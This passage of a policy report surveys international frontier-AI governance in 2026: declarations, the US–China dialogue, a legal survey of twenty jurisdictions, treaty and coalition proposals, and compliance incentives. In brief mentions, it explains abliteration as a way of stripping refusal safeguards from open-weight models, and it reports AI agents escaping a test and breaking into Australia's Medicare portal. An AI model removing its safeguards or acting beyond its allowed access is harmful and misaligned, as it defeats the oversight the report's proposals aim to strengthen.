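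The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent from the launch (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). Every country in Latin America and South Asia was also absent, and these are two of the regions where AWS found concentrations of hacked devices. The states that signed host no frontier developer, so they were asking mostly companies based elsewhere to act.

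The statement has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement neither creates an agency nor specifies the capability thresholds at which governments would have to meet. The leaders also ask companies for "mandatory" testing, which is odd because only governments can make testing mandatory, and none of the leaders promised to pass a law doing so.

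### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace, with about 50 people joining by video. Governments and companies signed the resulting declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia.

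Press reports from the time give a different list. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed six states, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI. The French presidency published the text under another title, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Neither list includes the United States, China, Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but his government did not sign.

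The signatories agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is a broad version of the third step in the argument for inclusion. They promised to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. These mechanisms would cover an agent escaping from a test at OpenAI, but not a copy of a published model on someone else's server.

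The developers acknowledged the risk that people will remove or get around the safeguards on open-weight models, "including abliteration". Abliteration means finding the pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with refusing a request, then editing the weights to suppress it. This can stop a model from refusing without further training on harmful examples. The developers said it was important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight models for research, innovation and safety, but they did not say how and set no conditions for publishing weights. Some signatories, such as Mistral, publish weights themselves, but the leading Chinese publishers of open weights have not accepted even this wording.

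The French group CeSIA says the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc stresses in a report that it contains no shared risk limits. Without such limits, a developer could test a model, publish an alarming result and release the model anyway without breaking its promise. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. The text also has no deadlines or penalties.

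Finland and Norway had some influence in Paris. The signatories cite the Call for Control as part of the groundwork, and they kept its themes of independent evaluation and incident reporting. But they dropped its requests for mandatory testing before release and for a new UN institution. The published texts don't show who objected. Britain, France and Japan, which had not signed the Call in September, were willing to sign this weaker version.

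### The US–China dialogue

The leading states are also talking to each other. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next round.

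Trump set limits at once, telling reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Bessent was more forthcoming on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This would be a real change for China, which is not part of the network of testing institutes. But VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

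Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day the new US rule on remote access to chips took effect. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for joint work against AI's safety risks and said the technology must always remain under human control.

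Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision an AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This would go beyond the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. So far the evidence for the agreement is a television interview, and the Chinese accounts mention human control only in general terms.

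The incident channel would be the most useful part for other states, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that Washington or Beijing will pass alerts on to them. Australia, for example, has an interest in being warned about such incidents because an OpenAI agent got into its Medicare portal in June. It is not part of the US–China dialogue or on the list of Paris signatories, who have only agreed to look into a mechanism.

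### What twenty middle powers require by law

To find out what middle powers require of developers, Schwab and four colleagues searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' publications in their twenty jurisdictions between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They used the same search terms everywhere and accepted only primary texts, not summaries or news reports.

The researchers looked for four kinds of provisions: duties to assess large-scale risks, tests of models or checks on claims about them, prohibitions and the monitoring that supports them, and reporting of serious incidents. When a completed search found no such provision, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction, through interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and by correspondence for the rest.

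The search produced 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, so most of these governments have noticed the same problems. But only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Of the 20 binding texts, 15 do not define general-purpose AI, which leaves it unclear whether they apply to a model's developer or only to companies that use the model.

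The gap is clearest in testing. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation, six of them binding. Ninety allow self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. Most of the provisions name a kind of test but not what would count as failing it. Only two texts, one from the EU and one from Britain, call for tests of a model's marginal risk.

The study's summary lists the European Union as the only jurisdiction that legally requires developers to test their models, but its detailed findings also count South Korea, because of its 2025 framework act. By either count, Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates have no such requirement. All six signed the Call for Control, so they have asked companies to accept mandatory testing that their own laws do not impose.

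South Africa is the extreme case, where the researchers found no relevant provision of any kind. The government had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April, five months before its president signed the Call. Kenya covers all four areas, but only in strategies and a bill that has not passed. Chile's bill has been before the legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

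Eight of the twenty countries have no rule for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI. One of them is Canada, which signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration and so twice endorsed better sharing of such reports. The study counted only duties that apply once serious harm has occurred, so the eight could include countries that require reports only of near misses.

Bans have a similar weakness. Of 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 specify no way to detect a breach. The jurisdictions also describe the same danger in incompatible ways. On loss of control, Emirati ethics principles say AI should not be able to hurt or deceive people autonomously, New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches, and Indian guidelines require human approval for critical actions. A company could satisfy one of these and fail another, and officials writing a common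 rule would have little shared wording to start from.

This working paper covers twenty jurisdictions, chosen for their range and for the languages the team could read, so its percentages don't describe middle powers in general. Its categories are based partly on European law, which helps the European Union rank first. It also leaves out defence and national security, where governments often keep the rules secret.

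The study is also limited because it examined texts rather than behaviour. The Japanese expert interviewed for it said that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so Japan's complete lack of binding rules in these areas may exaggerate how free developers are there. A strict law can also exaggerate how restricted developers are, since a regulator without staff may never enforce it.

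### Who can test a model

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body for evaluating AI, but only the European AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. It can fine developers of general-purpose models, but the European Commission is still building its ability to test them and has promised to fund an evaluation capacity by 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, but it has no statutory mandate and depends on companies agreeing to submit their closed models.

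The table below compares seven states on these points. All entries except the signatures come from Schwab and colleagues, who did not cover Sierra Leone and recorded an evaluation body only if one of the texts named it.

| State | Statements signed | Binding duty on developers to test | Public evaluation body |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Paris | No | Yes, without enforcement powers |
| Canada | Call and Paris | No | Yes, without enforcement powers |
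| Singapore | Call | No | Yes, without enforcement powers |
| South Korea | Neither | Yes, on the detailed findings | Yes, without enforcement powers |
| Kenya | Call | Only in a bill | None recorded |
| South Africa | Call | No | None recorded |
| Sierra Leone | Paris | Not studied | Not studied |

A state's signatures don't reliably predict its entries in the other columns. South Korea signed neither statement but has gone further in law than any other state in the table. Kenya helped found the international testing network, although the researchers found no evaluation body in its rules. States with a "yes" in the last column also vary widely. Canada, for example, is still expanding its institute, and its national research council recently advertised for people to evaluate frontier models.

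The Paris signatories want the network to make testing methods and results more accessible to countries in every region. A small state would then not have to invent its own tests, but it would still need engineers to run them and access to the model being tested. For a closed model, access depends on the developer and, since June 2026, on whether the US government allows it.

Because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, any government that could rent enough chips to run it and hire people who know what to look for could examine it without Moonshot's permission, but by then everyone else would have access to the weights too.

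## What forms of inclusive governance have been proposed?

The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration do not specify who would enforce the measures they propose. Researchers have published more detailed plans, and five cover the main options: an agency backed by control over chips, certification of whole countries, a treaty with the power to pause development, a coalition that middle powers start themselves, and a frontier model that several states build together. All five are still proposals. They differ on how much say a state without a frontier developer should have and on what happens to states that do not join.

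### An agency backed by control over chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) bases his plan on two nuclear institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safeguards for civil nuclear sites, inspects them and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) stops its members from exporting nuclear material to states that don't meet those safeguards. Under Belfield's plan, an International AI Agency would set and check safety standards for frontier models, and a Secure Chips Agreement would stop its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that don't meet those standards.

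National law would impose these duties on companies. A company would have to tell its government before starting a training run above a set amount of compute, currently 10²⁶ operations. It would also have to protect the weights, open its largest data centres to auditors and share its test results. In time, a regulator could block the release of a model that had done badly in independent tests. The agency would check that governments apply these rules, first through documents and remote monitoring and later, perhaps, through inspections.

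A state that failed the check could not import advanced chips until it complied. Belfield expects this to hurt, because chips go out of date within a few years and a state can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. The agreement would need active help only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, where the key suppliers are. A non-leading state that complied could buy chips and would get help with research, skills and computing infrastructure.

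The plan gives most states more obligations than decision-making power. Belfield wants the agency to grow out of the AI summits and the network of testing institutes, so the states that already run institutes would probably shape the standards. He accepts that critics may call the chip agreement unfair, as they do the nuclear treaty, and that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it.

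He also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. In 2026, excluding China would leave out the main publishers of open-weight models. A state shut out by the agreement might also turn to Chinese-made chips, which are less capable but improving.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would agree on minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would oversee their own companies, so developers would not have to reveal secrets to foreign inspectors. The plan excludes AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

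One proposal would use trade restrictions to penalize uncertified countries. Certified countries would refuse to import AI products whose supply chain includes an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell chips and AI models to uncertified countries. The proposal is based on civil aviation, where states can bar flights from countries that fall short of the international standard.

A certified state might also have to enforce the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. This would address a problem Barrett identified in large groups, where members have to agree on a penalty each time someone breaks the rules. Here the penalty would already be in each member's law, and members would have to coordinate to avoid applying it.

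Developing countries would keep access to the members' markets. They would have representatives on the board and could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, which would help a government without its own engineers. But Trager and colleagues note that powerful states may stay away unless they get extra influence, such as weighted votes or permanent seats. The IAEA reserves ten board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Less advanced states might also use a monitoring body to learn technical secrets, as some are believed to have done at the IAEA.

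The plan is weakest on software, because customs officers cannot stop a download as they can a shipment of chips. Governments would also have to decide which products the rule covers. A strict reading could include a car whose designers used an uncertified model for one component, and a ban that broad would be very hard to enforce. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that export controls would have to develop further to work for software.

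### A treaty with a power to pause development

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed proposals published since 2023 and combined parts of them into a "conditional" treaty. It would cover military as well as civilian models. Developers would have to let AI safety institutes or other public bodies test any model above a compute threshold at intervals during its development. The testers would have more access than an ordinary customer, possibly including the weights. Accredited private auditors would examine the developers' security and management.

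If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the states in the treaty would have to make sure that development paused. The listed provisions include no penalty for a state that refused and no separate rule on publishing model weights. Scholefield, Martin and Barten consider trade and benefit sharing the most promising incentives, and think the treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

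Under this treaty, the institutes would set the threshold, decide how to count compute and judge the results. Today most of them can't compel a developer to do anything, and most non-leading states have no institute. Security clearances might also limit an institute's most sensitive tests to models from its own country. Kenya, for example, would then have to accept an American institute's verdict on an American model. One remedy in the paper is regional institutes for states that can't afford their own. These would give smaller states some expertise, though not necessarily access to the weights.

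### Why compute thresholds weaken

All three plans use training compute to decide which models need attention. Regulators can estimate compute before training starts, but often learn what a model can do only afterwards. The plans' thresholds differ widely, however. Besides the figure from Trager and colleagues, *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists draft treaties by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil and by Tolga Bilge, and a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI. The last column below assumes that H100 chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

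| Threshold, in operations | Where it appears | H100 chips needed to reach it in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 1 |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, PauseAI | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ | California law, Belfield | 100,000 |

Any fixed compute threshold becomes less protective each year, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Kembery cites an estimate that this requirement falls 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁵ next year and less than 10²⁵ after about two years and four months. Given the plausible range for the estimate, the fall below 10²⁵ could take anywhere from a year and a half to more than three and a half years. Cheaper chips don't change this calculation, because the threshold is measured in operations,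 not dollars, but they let more developers afford a training run just below it.

Governments can revise the threshold, but they first have to agree on whether to raise or lower it. Belfield expects it to rise so that it still covers only a few of the largest models. That makes sense for finding new dangers at the frontier. But the threshold has to fall to keep covering a known danger, because each year a smaller training run can produce a model that poses it. As the threshold falls, it will also cover more harmless models, and more companies in more countries. A government could set a high threshold for notice before training and a low one for tests before release. Belfield's scheme partly does this, since it includes tests of smaller models before release.

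Miotti and Wasil propose that states meet at least once a year, but a threshold could become 2.7 times too high between annual meetings. Another proposal in the review is to revise the threshold every couple of months. This would limit the error to about 18 per cent but would be demanding for diplomats, which is one reason to let technical institutes set the threshold.

Researchers also disagree about which compute to count. If regulators count only a developer's own training run, the developer could train a published model further on security problems and stay far below every threshold except perhaps the lowest. Distillation causes a similar problem because the compute used to train the stronger model isn't included in the weaker one's total.

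### What a capability threshold would need

A rule based on what a model can do would avoid these problems. It might cover any model that can take over a company network without human help, however its developer trained it. To apply such a rule, governments would need to agree on a test, the score at which the rule applies, and the testing conditions. Small changes in prompt wording, better software tools or a larger token budget can all alter the result.

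They would also have to agree on the number of attempts. Suppose a model can complete a network attack one time in ten. Testers who gave it ten attempts, as the British and American institutes gave Kimi K3, would see no successes about 35 per cent of the time. With 50 attempts, that chance falls to about half a per cent. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would therefore prefer fewer attempts, and a treaty that let each country choose the number would encourage lenient testing.

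People who use a test score also need to agree on what it means. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer questions about a dangerous subject is probably safe in that respect, but one that can isn't necessarily dangerous. He proposes starting with evidence that would persuade policymakers to act, such as a controlled trial with beginners, and working backwards to a practical test. The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how difficult this is, since eight weeks of laboratory work did not settle the question.

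Miotti and Wasil propose that developers should have to show that a model is safe before going further, as companies in other high-risk industries do. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, has set a goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a language model, and the British institute has said that its tests can't certify a model as safe. For now, it is more practical to use compute to choose which models to test first, and test results to decide what their developers may do. Small biological design tools would need a separate rule, because a model like AlphaFold falls below every threshold in the table.

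### What inspectors could and could not see

Inspectors on the IAEA model would be most useful at large data centres. They could compare the chips there with an international register, open randomly chosen racks to look for tampering, interview staff, and check how the company protects its model weights. Belfield describes ways to do some of this remotely. An auditor could send a chip a mathematical challenge that it can solve in time only if it isn't running another task. The delay before the answer would also show roughly where the chip is. If the chip is 1,000 kilometres further away than its owner claims, the reply takes at least 6.7 milliseconds longer, because no signal travels faster than light.

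Governments can also look for undeclared data centres. *International Agreements on AI Safety* ranks customs and financial records as the most feasible source of evidence, followed by remote sensing such as satellite images, then inspections, and finally monitoring built into chips. All of these work much better for large sites. The 100,000 H100s in the bottom row of the table would draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide. A hundred of them would draw about 70 kilowatts, roughly as much as 60 American homes, and could go unnoticed in an ordinary office building.

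Even in a declared data centre, inspectors might not learn what the chips are doing. The check Belfield describes protects trade secrets by revealing only whether a chip is in use, so it could not distinguish a company training a model to attack networks from one answering customers' questions. More intrusive checks could distinguish them, but developers and their governments would worry about espionage. Belfield proposes limiting inspections to the largest sites and designing the visits to protect commercial secrets.

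The biggest difference from nuclear inspection is that AI models can be copied. If uranium leaves a site, an inspector can measure the loss, but copying a model's weights leaves nothing missing. An agency also couldn't trace the copies of a published model or notice someone removing its safeguards. Critics of the nuclear comparison often object that software is intangible, and Belfield replies that training needs huge, visible and expensive equipment. He is right about training at the frontier, but his reply doesn't address weights that have already been released or leaked.

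An agency also needs someone to act on its findings. The IAEA can refer a breach to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency with only that power could do little about a breach by either country. Belfield's chip agreement would avoid the veto, but the United States is one of the suppliers that would have to enforce it.

### A coalition that starts without the leading states

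A plan from late 2025 would have middle powers begin an agreement to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They would start without waiting for the United States or China. Middle powers can't win a race to build superintelligence, and on their own they can't make the leading states stop. Without an agreement, they might have to ally themselves with one leading state and hope that it respects their independence after it wins.

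The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The earliest members would therefore not have to confront the leading states while the coalition was still weak. The population condition also requires a broader coalition than the output condition alone would. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia easily have a fifth of world output, but less than a tenth of the world's population. The European Union and India alone would roughly meet both conditions.

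Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. If a country's AI research crossed agreed red lines, members would raise the penalties together, from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Acting together would spread any retaliation among them. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence, though international law does not clearly support that claim.

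To check compliance, the coalition could use a system that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) designed for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a draft agreement that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, by limiting the scale of training and banning some research. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how people use them. According to MIRI's *Summary*, states could, as a last resort, carry out limited cyber or military operations against the facilities involved. Scher and colleagues think the system would be technically sufficient today, though new methods of developing AI could weaken it. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

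The coalition's main problem is that the United States or China could stay out and train models openly. Better monitoring can expose a secret training run, but it would not solve this problem. The United States could also pressure members one at a time, for example by threatening their trade or defence. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the coalition together, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join. If a leading state believed that superintelligence was only a few years away, it might accept enormous economic losses to build it first.

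The coalition's power would depend on which states joined. If it included all the main chip-making states outside the United States and China, it could disrupt the supply of advanced chips to everyone else. A coalition of the European Union and India would have the Dutch lithography machines but not the Taiwanese chip factories. Non-leading states would write the rules themselves to a greater extent than under any other plan, but they would also bear most of the burden of enforcing them.

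### Building a frontier model together

Several states could develop frontier models together instead of trying to restrain the leading developers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computing power but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. Members would share the cost of a few large facilities, get guaranteed, cheap access to the models, and have more influence in negotiations with the United States and China. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 has since strengthened the argument for guaranteed access.

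It is uncertain whether the partnership could reach the frontier. In October 2025 the blueprint's source for compute data listed the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in the G7 countries other than the United States, and almost 14 times as many in the United States. If the 79,000 could all work on one job at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in just over five weeks.

Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of a leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to almost $21 billion. At the 2028 price, the European Union's commitments of more than €20 billion would buy roughly one cluster. The partnership would have to compensate with new methods, and the blueprint cites DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that cheaper approaches can come close to the frontier.

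The blueprint also claims that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This count includes people born in, say, Canada or India who now work in California, and it doesn't show how many of them would move back.

The partnership would bind only its members, mainly on money and intellectual property. The blueprint includes no danger level at which work must stop, no outside checks and no penalties. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish the weights. Abecassis and colleagues see an advantage in members having different interests, because this would make it harder to withhold the technology from everyone else and so would spread the benefits. It could also make it harder to hold back dangerous weights. Sierra Leone has too few resources to count as a bridge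 power, although states like it might join as research partners.

A new frontier developer would also be a new competitor. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race to build it increases the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. The paper is about the United States, but another entrant could make the same race faster and harder to stop.

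Abecassis and colleagues don't discuss this objection directly. The closest they come is to argue that the partnership could have influence without leading the frontier, and could concentrate on reliable models instead of short-term profit. They expect many researchers would prefer to work for a responsible project. Other developers might then improve their practices to compete for the same people, in a "race to the top".

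That could happen, but the blueprint offers little evidence that it would outweigh the added competition. It also tells members to act quickly before the opportunity closes and to aim to track "or even surpass" the frontier. A project under that pressure would be tempted to neglect safety much as a company would. The objection would be weaker if the members agreed in advance to stop if certain dangers appeared and to let outsiders check that they had, but the founders would have to add those rules.

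Two alternatives would avoid adding a competitor. Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the main Western companies that would gradually absorb their separate projects. He ranks it above private or purely national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to help the United States and use its need for their help as leverage. Either approach would leave America's partners dependent on its good faith, which the bridge powers want to avoid.

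### One dangerous release under five plans

If a company in a country that has joined none of these arrangements wants to publish the weights of a model that can break into well-defended networks, the outcome depends mostly on whether the company has already trained the model.

| Plan | If the company still needs chips | If training has finished |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and chip agreement | Prevents or delays the release | Misses it |
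| Certification of countries | Delays it, and gives the government a reason to stop it | Prevents it only if the government gives in to trade pressure |
| Conditional treaty | May detect the training if the company rents chips in a member state | Misses it |
| Middle-power coalition | Delays it if chip-making states have joined | Misses it unless the research crossed a red line |
| Joint development | Misses it | Misses it, but members' own model may help them repair software |

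Chip controls are the main obstacle while the company is still planning its training run. If it tried to rent chips in a member state, the cloud provider would have to report a large job under Belfield's plan or the conditional treaty, and refuse an unlicensed customer under Trager and colleagues' plan. The company could still use chips it already owned or buy smuggled ones. It might not need many, since it could start from another company's published weights. The job could then be too small to be detected under any of the plans.

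Once training has finished, only pressure on the company's government could still prevent the release. Certification is the best of the five at this stage. A company that gives its model away has few sales to lose, but other exporters in the same country might lose a lot and would want their government to intervene. The threat of a trade penalty would have to exist already, because test results may arrive only days before a release, as they did with Kimi K3, leaving too little time to negotiate one.

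The middle-power coalition would have similar means of economic pressure, but its red lines concern research that could lead to superintelligence. A model could be good enough at hacking to endanger hospitals without coming close to crossing those red lines. The members would have to add a separate red line for publishing dangerous weights to cover this case.

The threat of lost trade would also work far better against a small country than against China. Certified states could do without AI products from a country the size of Uruguay, but refusing every Chinese product that contains uncertified AI would be so expensive that Beijing might not believe they would do it.

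If the company's country had been a member, governments would have had better options. Under Belfield's plan, its regulator could eventually block the release. A certified country would have to enforce any limits on publication in the common standards. Under the conditional treaty, testers could find the hacking ability during training, while only the developer had the weights.

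## What would persuade non-leading states to join and comply?

A rule on publishing model weights can stop a company only if the company's government agrees to enforce it. Before agreeing, the government will compare what it would gain with what it would give up. It has reason to join if

S + A + P > C + F

S is the safety the country gains from its own participation, A is the access and aid it gets for joining, and P is the penalties it avoids. C is the cost of compliance, such as inspectors' salaries. F is the value of the uses it gives up, such as income from data-centre customers it would have to turn away.

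S is often smaller than it looks. A country enjoys most of the safety that other members produce whether or not it joins, so S includes only the safety that the country's own effort adds. For a small state with few chips, S may be close to zero even if the agreement as a whole protects that state well.

### A worked example

Suppose a small country has one large data centre and no AI developer. An agreement would require it to check who rents the centre's chips and to report serious incidents. The numbers below are invented.

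| Millions of dollars a year | Without aid | With aid |
|---|---|---|
| Safety from its own participation | 5 | 5 |
| Access and aid | 0 | 12 |
| Penalties avoided | 4 | 4 |
| Total gains | 9 | 21 |
| Cost of compliance | 12 | 12 |
| Forgone uses | 6 | 6 |
| Total costs | 18 | 18 |
| Decision | Stay out | Join |

Any aid worth more than $9 million a year would change the country's decision, and the other members might be glad to pay it. If they gain $30 million a year from this country's safety checks, they could offer $12 million a year and still be $18 million better off.

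The country could also join, collect the aid and never check anyone. Cheating would save it $18 million in costs but lose it safety worth $5 million, for a net gain of $13 million. If the other members caught it, it would lose the aid and face penalties, which together come to $16 million. It therefore has reason to comply only if the chance of getting caught is more than 13 in 16, or about 81 per cent.

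The form of the aid can lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. Suppose half the aid is access to AI models, and the other half is trained inspectors and equipment instead of cash. A government that never inspects gets nothing from the second half, so cheating saves it only $12 million, and a 70 per cent chance of detection is enough.

### Four precedents

The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies mainly on offering states access to civilian nuclear technology. Since 1970, members without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them and have let IAEA inspectors check their civilian sites. In return, they can buy reactors and get help with nuclear power and medicine. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and about nine have it today. This exchange is only part of the reason the number stayed low, because West Germany and Japan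 also had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes. Iraq was a member when it secretly worked on a bomb, and inspectors learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Nuclear inspectors can detect a weapons programme by measuring uranium enrichment. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. AI inspectors would lack this advantage because the same model can help a hospital repair its software and help a criminal attack it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also mentions the prominent role of non-state actors in AI, which means that a government's promise covers less of what happens on its territory.

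The Montreal Protocol combines aid with penalties. In 1990, richer members agreed to pay the extra costs poorer members faced in replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, through a Multilateral Fund. Poorer members also had about ten more years to comply. Members stopped trading the chemicals with countries that stayed outside. Every UN member has since joined, and use of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent. The trade rules were already in the 1987 text, but China and India joined only after the money was offered, which suggests that the fund mattered more to them. However, the first trade bans took effect only in 1990, so the dates can't fully separate the effect of the bans from that of the fund.

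Countries that complied with the ozone treaty could still have refrigerators because companies had substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals. A country that gave up a powerful open-weight model might have no equal replacement unless a leading state supplied one. Violations of the ozone treaty can also be detected in the air, whereas copying a model leaves no comparable trace. When emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

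Aviation safety depends more on penalties. The International Civil Aviation Organization has audited governments since 1999, checking their laws, inspectors and licensing, but it can't ground an airline. The United States and the European Union make their own assessments and restrict airlines from countries that fail. The European Union banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, let some return from 2009 as oversight improved, and lifted the last restrictions in 2018. In 2006 it had banned airlines certified in Sierra Leone, and that ban was still in place in 2025. Indonesia had a large airline industry to save and the means to reform, while Sierra Leone had much less of either, so the penalty did not bring it into compliance.

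A country can refuse an airline more easily than an AI model, because the airline has to land there and the model can be downloaded. AI regulators also have no agreed standard for deciding whether a model is safe, whereas aviation regulators can judge airlines using decades of accident reports.

The fourth precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. It sets standards and publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Banks then check customers and payments from those countries more closely. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that a listing cuts a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. South Africa entered the list in February 2023 and left in October 2025, after completing a 22-point plan.

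Governments clearly respond to the money-laundering list, but there is much less evidence that it reduces money laundering. A ministry can pass a law to get off the list and then enforce it loosely. The list is also applied unevenly. The United States never appeared on it, although for years it let people hide who owned American companies. An AI list might be as lenient toward the leading states. It would also have less force, because model downloads don't pass through a small group of intermediaries the way international payments usually pass through a few large banks. It could still work for chips and cloud services, which have few suppliers.

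### What leading states could offer

Existing proposals are often vague about benefits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft text, commits states only to "collaborate in good-faith" on distributing them, which a finance minister couldn't include in a budget. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that security agreements often offer more definite benefits, such as the support for peaceful chemistry that comes with the chemical weapons ban.

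Most governments would notice an offer of access to models first. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop models and distribute them to countries that companies serve poorly. The collaborative could negotiate one large contract for many small states, as vaccine programmes do. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that members of a joint laboratory share the economic benefits without seeing its internal research. Leading states may also gain from sharing, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes could increase their share of the world market.

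Compute for testing would cost little. Kimi K3 needs about 64 chips to run, so if each rents for $2.50 an hour, a government could run the model all year for about $1.4 million. Lending those chips would not create a new frontier developer, because even 64 H100s would need about 124 years to complete the 10²⁶ operations in California's definition of a frontier model. Someone could use the chips to strip the safeguards from a published model, but criminals can already rent chips to do that.

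Neighbouring states could share one testing facility, since few have enough models to keep their own busy all year. Its engineers could examine open-weight models in local languages and help investigate incidents. Training these engineers makes compliance easier, but some will leave for better-paid jobs abroad, so a single course is not enough. A country with three cybersecurity specialists cannot meet the 24-hour reporting rule, but it might manage with ten and a regional team on call.

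Sharing test methods carries some risk. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) points out that the British and American institutes get more direct information because the frontier companies are in their jurisdictions. Passing it to other institutes can build agreement about the dangers, but it raises the chance of a leak, and some of the information could help with misuse. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests sharing techniques that reduce everyone's risk without revealing commercial or military secrets, such as a reliable way to stop a system from copying and improving itself without human approval.

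### Supervised access or a copy of the weights

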